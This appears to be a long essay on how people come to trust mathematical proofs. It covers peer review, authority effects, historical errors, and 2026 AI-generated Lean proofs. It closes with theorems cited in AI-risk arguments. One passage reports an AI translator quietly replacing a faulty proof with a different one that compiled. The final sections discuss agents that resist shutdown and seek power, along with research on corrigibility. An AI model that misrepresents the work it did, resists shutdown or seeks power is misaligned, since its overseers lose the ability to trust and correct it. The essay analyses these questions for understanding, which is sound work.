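In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, meaning that a competent reader should be able to become convinced of the theorem by considering the written proof alone, without trusting the author. He uses this requirement to explain why mathematicians reject some arguments that are almost certain to give the right answer.

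One such argument uses the Miller–Rabin test, which Jackson describes. To test whether a large number n is prime, a computer picks a smaller number b and does a calculation that may show that n is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the possible values of b will show it. The chance that k randomly chosen values all miss it is therefore at most 1/4^k, which is less than one in a million for ten values.

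But a reader has to trust that the author picked the values of b at random. The number 2,047 is composite, since it equals 23 × 89, but it passes the test for b = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. If an author reported these ten results, a reader could repeat every calculation correctly and still wrongly conclude that 2,047 is prime. These values look suspicious because they are all powers of 2, but a longer list from a cleverer author might not. In a transferable proof, it doesn't matter how the author found the steps, or even whether the author is honest.

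Jackson thinks mathematicians are inconsistent when they refuse to let random tests establish theorems. They accept the four-colour theorem although a computer did much of the work in its proof, and their trust in computers rests on experience, not deduction. He would accept a theorem on the strength of a random test if the test's chance of error were as small as the chance of a computer malfunction. A reader who ran the test with her own random numbers would have excellent evidence from that experiment, but anyone she told would have to trust her or run another.

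Ordinary proofs also fall short of Easwaran's ideal. Don Fallis's *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003) distinguishes steps that an author has checked but left out for brevity from steps that the author never tried to verify directly. Fallis calls the unverified steps untraversed gaps, and argues that mathematicians sometimes consider them acceptable, including some that nobody in the community has ever filled. A proof with such a gap may still be transferable if any competent reader could fill the gap, but until somebody tries, mathematicians are assuming that one could.

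Length makes the problem worse. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem about minimal surfaces is 1,728 pages long. Thomas Hales, who led a project to check his own proof of the Kepler conjecture with proof assistants, asked whether he could cite the theorem because of the author's and editors' reputations, or should try to understand the details. He thought he would be lucky to work through the proof in a year.

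### What referees check

Many people who endorse a theorem assume that a referee has evaluated the proof for them. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, questioned 27 editors of mathematical journals and received 13 replies. Of the 11 who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted some of them checked. One of the six added that he was happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3 per cent of referees check correctness well. The average estimate was 61.3 per cent among editors of top journals and 42.5 per cent among editors of middle-ranking ones.

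These are the impressions of a few editors, though editors have little reason to criticize their own referees. Nathanson, a number theorist, is harsher. He thinks most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, because the referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. The only evidence he offers is that he often finds mistakes when he reads journal articles.

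How closely a referee checks a paper may also depend on who wrote it. One editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, but that good results from a less known author need a full check. A mathematician in another study said that when he was short of time, he tended to believe a famous author and leave the responsibility with the author. An outsider who trusts a theorem both because its author is eminent and because it passed peer review may therefore be counting the author's eminence twice.

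Geist and colleagues describe the publication of a famous economics theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. The journal's associate editor chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway. They relied on another referee's report, which was a few lines long and included four typographical corrections, and on a comment by the associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly himself. Economists soon accepted the theorem.

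Referees seem to apply a more definite standard in deductive fields than in some others. Geist and colleagues measured how often referees agreed about which papers to accept, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, while two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. But these referees were judging whether to accept a paper, and they could have agreed about that without checking its proofs.

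According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020), many mathematicians want several experts to say that they have checked a proof, beyond a referee's approval, before they rely on the theorem. Experts check in different ways, depending on their background and preferences, so each may find mistakes the others miss. Suppose one new proof in five contains a serious error, and a checker has an even chance of finding it. After one expert has found nothing wrong, the chance of an error is 11 per cent. After four experts have found nothing, it is 1.5 per cent if their checks are independent, but still 11 per cent if they would all miss the same errors.

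### Whether the author's name changes the verdict

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested whether mathematicians judge an argument differently when they know who wrote it. In their first experiment, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments online and rated how persuaded they were from 0 to 100 per cent. The arguments were an informal one by Timothy Gowers about the digits of π, a picture by J. E. Littlewood supporting a theorem about fixed points, and a formal textbook proof about prime numbers. For each argument, the experimenters randomly chose which readers saw the source.

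Readers who knew that Gowers had written the informal argument rated it 8 points higher on average. Littlewood's name raised researchers' ratings of his picture by 17 points but had no significant effect on the ratings of students, many of whom had learned that a picture is never a proof. Naming the textbook as the source of the formal proof made no significant difference to either group's ratings, which averaged around 80 per cent.

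Because a textbook might have had less authority than a famous mathematician, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos replaced the textbook's proof with a harder formal proof by George Pólya in the second experiment, which involved 71 American mathematicians. Pólya's name made no difference, while Gowers's and Littlewood's names again raised the ratings of their arguments. In the third experiment, the researchers told 214 mathematicians to use only the information in the argument, but the names of Gowers and Littlewood still had an effect.

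Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's authority matters only when a reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. Relying on authority in that case is reasonable because, as one participant pointed out, a reputable mathematician would presumably say so if he knew of evidence against his claim. The finding is reassuring about short formal proofs, although the textbook result in the third experiment was not far from statistical significance. It is less reassuring about very long or difficult proofs. They predict that authority would matter for those too, because readers who cannot follow a proof completely remain uncertain about it.

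The author's identity may sometimes matter even for proofs. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments, supposedly by other mathematicians or by students. Their verdicts on identical arguments varied with the supposed author. They may have expected students to spell out steps that a colleague could omit, in which case they were judging the writer's understanding more than the theorem.

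### Kempe, Voevodsky and Mochizuki

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe, an English barrister and mathematician, published a proof in 1879. Calude and colleagues say that, despite careful checking, nobody spotted the error in it until Percy Heawood did eleven years later.

Kempe's method was to leave out one country with at most five neighbours, colour the rest of the map, and then swap pairs of colours in parts of it until a colour became available for the missing country. When there were five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap worked on its own, but the first could change the colouring in a way that made the second fail.

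An outsider in 1885 had good reason to endorse the four-colour theorem. Kempe had published his proof in a respectable journal, nobody had objected, and nobody had found a map that needed five colours. Peter Guthrie Tait had published another proof, which was also wrong. The only warning sign was that the theorem had few uses, so other mathematicians were unlikely to discover the mistake by building on it. The outsider would have been right about the theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 using some of Kempe's ideas. But only someone who evaluated Kempe's argument could learn, as Heawood did, that it proved that five colours are enough, but not that four are.

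The warning signs were easier to see in the case of Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002. Around 1990, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that a certain kind of algebraic object could represent any shape, if one ignores stretching and bending. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that an ordinary sphere was a counterexample. He could not say where their proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been his. Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. He later said that other researchers had stopped using it but that nobody had challenged him, partly because of his and Kapranov's reputations. An outsider could not have settled the question, but could have found Simpson's paper and noticed that nobody had refuted it.

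Another of Voevodsky's papers gives reason to doubt that later users will find mistakes. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used its results, but none of them noticed that an important lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered this only in 1999 or 2000, when he was lecturing on the material and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications, but an outsider could not have detected the error by counting the paper's readers and users. Voevodsky spent much of his later career promoting proof assistants.

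In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in four papers that total about 500 pages and depend on a theory he had invented. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, these primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is smaller than c. The conjecture is that for any power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

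In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the argument for Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, has since claimed to complete the argument in his own way, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts this.

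Mochizuki and a group of colleagues still regard the conjecture as proved, while most number theorists elsewhere do not. Granville lists Mochizuki's work among mistakes that mathematicians accepted for a while, but many never accepted it. In 2025, Mochizuki supported using a proof assistant to settle the dispute.

An outsider who relied on peer review would now accept the theorem, but could also find out that the journal belongs to the author's institute and that two specialists have publicly identified the step they reject. Following Easwaran's requirement, the outsider could ask whether competent readers with no connection to the author have been convinced by reading the proof. De Branges had such readers in the Leningrad seminar within months, while Mochizuki, after more than a decade, has persuaded few number theorists outside his own circle.

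## What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

A proof assistant could in principle settle the dispute over Mochizuki's proof, because it would check every step, including the one his critics reject, and nobody's reputation would affect the result. Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand, which took so long that few attempted it for new research. In 2026 AI systems began to write them in hours, and mathematicians accepted the solution to a famous problem mainly because a computer had checked it.

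### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a proof assistant that many mathematicians now use. The user first writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's language. The rule about divisibility by 3, for example, appears in Lean's main library, Mathlib, as

3 ∣ n ↔ 3 ∣ (digits 10 n).sum

The upright bar means "divides" and the double arrow means "exactly when", so 3 divides n exactly when it divides the sum of n's digits. The 10 is the base, which Lean's function for listing a number's digits requires, so the programmer who applied the rule in base eight would have had a warning here.

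Next the user writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands, such as one that simplifies an equation. Lean expands these into a complete proof, in which every step applies one of a small set of logical rules. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows the rules and that the last one gives the stated theorem. If so, the code compiles, and if not, Lean reports an error, regardless of the author's reputation.

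A person who relies on a yes still has to trust:

- the checker, meaning the kernel and the computer it runs on
- the axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean takes without proof
- the definitions of the terms in the statement
- the match between the formal statement and the claim that people make in ordinary language

The checker is the least worrying part to trust. Programmers have found bugs in kernels, the core programs that verify proofs, but a kernel is small enough for an expert to read in full, and anyone who doubts one can check the proof with another. The axioms are also easy to inspect. Lean has three standard axioms, which few mathematicians would object to, and a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem. The command is worth running because users can add their own axioms or fill a missing step with "sorry", which Lean allows with a warning.

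Definitions need more care. Lean defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0, and for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) it also defines 2 − 3 as 0, because every operation has to return a value. Experienced users know this, but an unwary reader could easily think a theorem about fractions means more than it does.

No program can guarantee that a formal statement matches the informal claim. When OpenAI announced ten results with Lean proofs in the summer of 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, but the model had found solutions that others had already published.

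### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and some three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After several years its head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but could not certify the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published the paper in 2005.

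Hales wanted more than this, and in 2003 he had started a project to check the proof with the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. He expected it to take about 20 years of work. He and 21 colleagues finished in August 2014. They worked from a new text by Hales that differed from the 1998 proof in many details, so the formal proof established the conjecture but did not certify the manuscript that had exhausted the referees. The team checked one part in Isabelle and gave its conclusion to HOL Light as an assumption, so a reader has to trust that they copied it correctly.

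The formal statement is short. A packing is a set of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of balls of radius 1. For every packing there is a constant c such that, for every distance r of at least 1,

number of points within r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Each small ball has a volume of 4π/3, and a large ball of radius r has a volume of 4πr³/3. Dividing both sides of the inequality by r³ gives roughly the share of the large ball that the small ones fill, which is at most π/√18, or 74.05 per cent, plus a term c/r that approaches zero as r grows. A patient reader with school mathematics can confirm, without looking at the proof, that this is what Kepler meant.

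### The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

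On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that an unreleased model had found such a singularity. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could yet check the claim. OpenAI then published a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and its GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean code.

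Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. He assumes that research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for 166 pages. The factor of 20 is a guess, and many copies of Astra may have worked at once during those 17 hours. But even at the textbook rate, one person would have needed more than three years of full-time work. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, can therefore save years of human work.

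The official problem has four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would solve it. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force acting on it always keeps moving smoothly. Under C and D, the motion can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they write the problem down, because they assumed it made no difference. The proof therefore solves the prize problem but doesn't decide whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. A reader who saw only that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" could easily have thought the proof settled that question too.

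Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, had spent months on an approach that uses the force. They released AI-assisted proofs about related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that he believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. He also says the company offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI replies that it had heard only a rumour, saw none of their work before they released it, and offered them a joint announcement. It concedes that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Lean can't settle this dispute, because the same code would compile wherever the ideas came from.

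On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a letter warning that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". One of them was Deligne, who was taking careful notes when Voevodsky discovered his own mistake. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that they also complained that companies often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work.

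Mathematicians who tried to read OpenAI's paper complained that it was hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. But few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Gómez-Serrano said that the Lean code had compiled as expected, and that the community therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

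Most of the mathematicians who agreed had not evaluated the proof themselves. They relied on one computer check, so an outsider who counted them would be counting the same evidence many times, as with the ten experts who repeat one source. The check is a very good source, and anyone with the right software can rerun it. But someone still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it matches the prize problem, because rerunning the check would not reveal a mismatch.

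### Whether the code matches the paper

When mathematicians call "the proof" correct, they could mean the proof in the paper or the proof in the code. In October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two differ.

They illustrate the problem with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a faulty proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean:

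x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative

The equation is false. When x is 0, the left side is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which cannot be negative because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0. Astra's Lean code used the correct factorization, and it compiled. A user who saw only that the code had compiled might conclude that the faulty proof was right.

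This can happen whenever an AI system keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another proof, and the process doesn't check whether the system followed the original argument.

The mismatches in OpenAI's proof are subtler. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation whose solution, S, depends on a smooth function F, and it limits how large S and its derivatives can be. (A derivative measures how fast a function changes, and one can take derivatives of derivatives.) Let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest size that F, or any of its derivatives up to order r, reaches. Then, for each m,

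- Paper: ‖S‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Code: ‖S‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where the constants C and K may depend on m but not on F. To control S, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F and the code needs five. The code's result is weaker because ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ is never smaller than ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ and may be much larger.

Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies and add up their effects. Ignoring constants, taking m derivatives of S multiplies the wave at frequency k by at most |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation multiplies it by at most another |k|. In the paper, the m + 4 derivatives of F give a factor of 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves at most 1/|k|³. The sum of these terms is finite in two dimensions. The code uses a supporting result with a fourth power in place of the cube, so it needs one more derivative of F.

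The difference may be harmless. F is smooth, so the fifth extra derivative always exists, and the code proves the main theorem using the weaker bound. But the code doesn't verify the paper's bound, which another mathematician might want to use.

The paper and the code differ more at equation 10.19, a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions. The code's bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and the code uses a different argument to prove it. Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to look for discrepancies in both passages, and it found them in just over three minutes each time. This suggests that AI can produce mistranslations but can also help people find them.

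Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This would explain the mismatches, but it would also mean that no computer has checked the 166-page paper. The paper would then deserve no more trust than any other new manuscript before refereeing, even though it is the version mathematicians are trying to learn from.

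### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result about translation. Suppose a textbook author picks a polynomial p from a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists, so on their account a faithful translator must find out whether it does.

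If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then n does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Lean code can hide this, because the function it uses to find the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. So n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the remark compiles without an error.

No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial with at least nine x variables, whether n exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Even a machine that could solve it would be unable to decide whether n always exists. More complicated definitions of n make the task harder still, without limit.

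The result applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or report that none exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", and human translators presumably can't meet the stricter standard either. A careful person could add the existence of n to the formal statement as an explicit assumption, where readers would see it. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often translators make mistakes in ordinary mathematics.

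In the spring of 2026 Meta announced a library of 45,000 verified Lean declarations from its attempt to translate 26 textbooks. Lean users soon objected. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. The project had mostly used other AI systems to check whether its translations were faithful.

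For a non-expert, a mistranslated theorem statement is worse than a mismatch between the formal proof and the paper's proof. When OpenAI's code uses a different argument from its paper, it can still prove the same theorem, but if the formal statement is wrong, the code proves a different theorem.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's next Millennium Prize claim led to a dispute about what a machine-checked proof leaves to trust. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical construction and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part.

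This time OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof. It left that decision to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, who said they first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians called for its immediate release. Until the committee finished, outsiders had little more than the company's word that the proof was correct.

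On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee had checked that the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, and it published the roughly one million lines of code. It still withheld the written proof, which members said they did not claim to understand fully. They had endorsed the theorem without fully evaluating the proof, which is reasonable if the code compiles and states the right theorem.

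Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longstanding critic of hype in physics, denies that it is. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) he quotes the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory. Weak existence means, roughly, that some sequence of approximations to the theory has a limit, even if little is known about the limit. Woit says OpenAI has proved only weak existence.

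Jaffe was on the committee and presumably knows what he and Witten meant to exclude. Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", which doesn't quite answer the objection. A non-expert can read the exclusion but can't tell whether the theorem in the code falls under it, so he again has to choose between experts.

In late November the committee gave in to the controversy and released the written proof, along with material on other theories. Woit (2026) calls the committee's assessments of that other material highly incomplete in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He also objects that OpenAI's "unified completion of the Standard Model" has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model of particle physics uses to explain why some particles have mass. If he is right, OpenAI's description is misleading even if the theorem is correct, and a proof assistant would not detect that.

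### What changes for a non-expert

Before proof assistants, someone deciding whether to endorse a new theorem had to trust that several competent people had followed the whole proof. If a Lean version compiles without extra axioms, they mainly need to trust that competent people have read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually a much smaller job. Many people could check the statement of the Kepler conjecture, but checking the one for Yang–Mills took five eminent physicists, and critics still dispute their conclusion. A non-expert therefore needs to know who has compared the formal statement with the claim, and whether any of them are independent of the people who announced the result.

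A machine check doesn't show why a theorem is true or how far the reasoning behind it extends. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem beyond the case it covers, for example to a real AI system, still needs somebody who understands the proof. It is possible that nobody yet understands the proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem.

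## Theorems cited in arguments about AI risk

Writers on AI safety often support their predictions about advanced AI systems with theorems. A non-expert can endorse the main ones with some confidence, because even the critics of these arguments rarely dispute the proofs. But an argument that uses a theorem to predict how machines will behave depends on the answers to three questions:

- Is the theorem true?
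- Does it say what people cite it for?
- Do its conditions hold of real systems?

Mathematicians can answer the first question. Answering the second requires comparing the theorem's statement with the claim it is supposed to support, just as somebody had to compare OpenAI's Lean code with the prize problem. The third concerns the applicability premise, the further assumption needed to apply a theorem about a mathematical model to real systems. The programmer who tested numbers for divisibility by 3 in base eight relied on a true theorem but a false applicability premise. Even if mathematicians all agree about a theorem, they may have no special knowledge of whether it applies to a machine.

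### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain. Suppose a lottery leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. If u is a function that gives each outcome a number, called its utility, the lottery's expected utility is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

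The theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
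- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Economists call such an agent an expected utility maximiser, although it need not do any calculation.

Writers on AI safety have cited this theorem and several related ones to support a different claim, that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, in what philosophers call a money pump, an agent pays a cent to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, another to swap strawberry for chocolate and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. It ends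 up with the ice cream it started with and three cents less.

Proponents of this argument then reason that a sufficiently advanced AI system would not throw away things it values, and so would maximise expected utility. They typically add that such a system would probably try to gain resources and resist being shut down.

### What the cited theorems say

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that no theorem says that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He checks the theorems that people had cited:

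- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem connect axioms with expected utility, but do not mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief and place no limits on its preferences.
- Cox's theorem also concerns only degrees of belief.
- The complete class theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it starts by assuming completeness and transitivity.

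Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. In Thornley's example, a person has to choose between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding or removing a dollar would give her a preference, as it would with two pots of ten dollars. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar (A−), even though she prefers A to A−. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

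No utility function can represent these preferences. If it gave A, B and A− the same number, it would leave out her preference for A over A−. If it gave different numbers to A and B, or to B and A−, it would imply a preference she doesn't have.

She can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Suppose she can take A now or move on to a choice between B (the album) and A− (A less a dollar). She doesn't prefer A to B, so she might move on. She doesn't prefer B to A− either, so without the rule she might then take A− and lose a dollar for nothing. With the rule, she can't take A− after turning down A, so she takes the album. She hasn't acted against any preference, because she had none between B and A−.

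Thornley proves that this works generally for agents who have transitive strict preferences, know what choices are coming and can plan ahead. Such an agent avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, so the claim that people attributed to the theorems is false.

A commenter found a flaw in the original rule. Suppose an agent turns down £50 for a gamble that might pay £100, and wins nothing. If it is then offered £49, under the rule it must refuse, because £49 is worse than the £50 it turned down. Thornley agreed, and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since its earlier choice.

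He says the error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, although anyone could have found it by looking up the cited theorems. His appendix quotes 14 papers, posts and other pieces that contain it. One of them, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, criticises the conclusion people drew from the theorems but accepts the usual description of the theorems themselves.

At least four of these 14 pieces are essays by Yudkowsky, discussions of his essays or dialogues with him, so they were not independent, though an outsider might have counted them as 14 expert endorsements.

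### Replies to Thornley

Habryka, who debated epistemic modesty with Lewis, objected that Thornley's title was wrong because the cited results are real theorems and are relevant to whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Habryka compared the post to one claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley replied that people could use the phrase "coherence theorem" however they liked, but that the claim in the argument would still be false.

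Habryka's objection to the title is reasonable, but it does not make the argument sound. The argument requires a theorem about dominated strategies, and a theorem about coherence in some looser sense is not enough.

He also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Other commenters suggested a system that copies human preferences, which are incomplete, and one that lacks the resources to compare every pair of options. Another doubted that gaps in preferences would remain in a highly intelligent system, because it could think harder about whether it wanted the egg or the album. This seems plausible for some choices, but more thought doesn't always produce a ranking, for example when someone is choosing between two careers.

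A better reply is that following Thornley's rule may gradually make an agent appear to have complete preferences. Once it has turned down the egg for the album, it must refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as it would if it preferred the album. Thornley concedes that after a wide enough variety of choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete. He adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

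Some arguments for completeness are not presented as theorems. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His argument for completeness assumes that a rational agent's choice depends only on the options still ahead of it, which rules out Thornley's rule because that rule depends on options already rejected. His arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. However, Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while an engineer wants to know what a trained system will do. Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) also questions the use of expected utility theory to predict advanced AI.

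The theorems are true, but they don't prove the claims people cited them to support. Whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences remains an open question.

### What the assumption cost research on shutdown

Thornley's point matters for the shutdown problem, the problem of building a capable agent that will let people turn it off. If the agent's preferences are complete, it must prefer to keep running, prefer to stop, or be indifferent. An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to disable its off switch, and one that prefers to stop has a reason to press the switch itself. An indifferent agent has neither reason, but a small extra reward for continuing would make it prefer to keep running. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined several ways to make an agent indifferent and found none that clearly met all their requirements.

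In February 2024, a year after his critique, Thornley published *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. He proposed training agents to have preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, but preferential gaps between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. A small extra reward for running longer would not close the gap, just as the extra dollar did not close the gap between the egg and the album. In 2025 he proved that such agents, if they meet certain other conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely they are to be shut down at any given time.

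Anyone who believed that advanced agents must have complete preferences had a reason not to try this, though nobody can know whether researchers would have tried it sooner without that belief. Thornley's own theorem also needs an applicability premise, that developers can train a powerful system to have the preferences he describes. He and his colleagues have trained agents to behave in roughly this way in small grid-like environments, which is some evidence for the premise but only weak evidence about more powerful systems.

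### The power-seeking theorems

Many people who worry about advanced AI accept instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. In 2021 Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which gave the idea a mathematical form.

A small example illustrates their result. An agent chooses once between shutting down and going to a room from which it can reach any of three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and cares only about the reward there. Suppose the rewards for the four end states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which gives 24 possible assignments. In six of these, shutdown has the highest reward, so the agent should shut down. In the other 18, another state is best, so the agent should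 go to the room. Three quarters of the reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 other end states, the share would be 99 per cent.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, says how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. If we draw every reward at random between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 0.5, the average of one random number. The power of the room is 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

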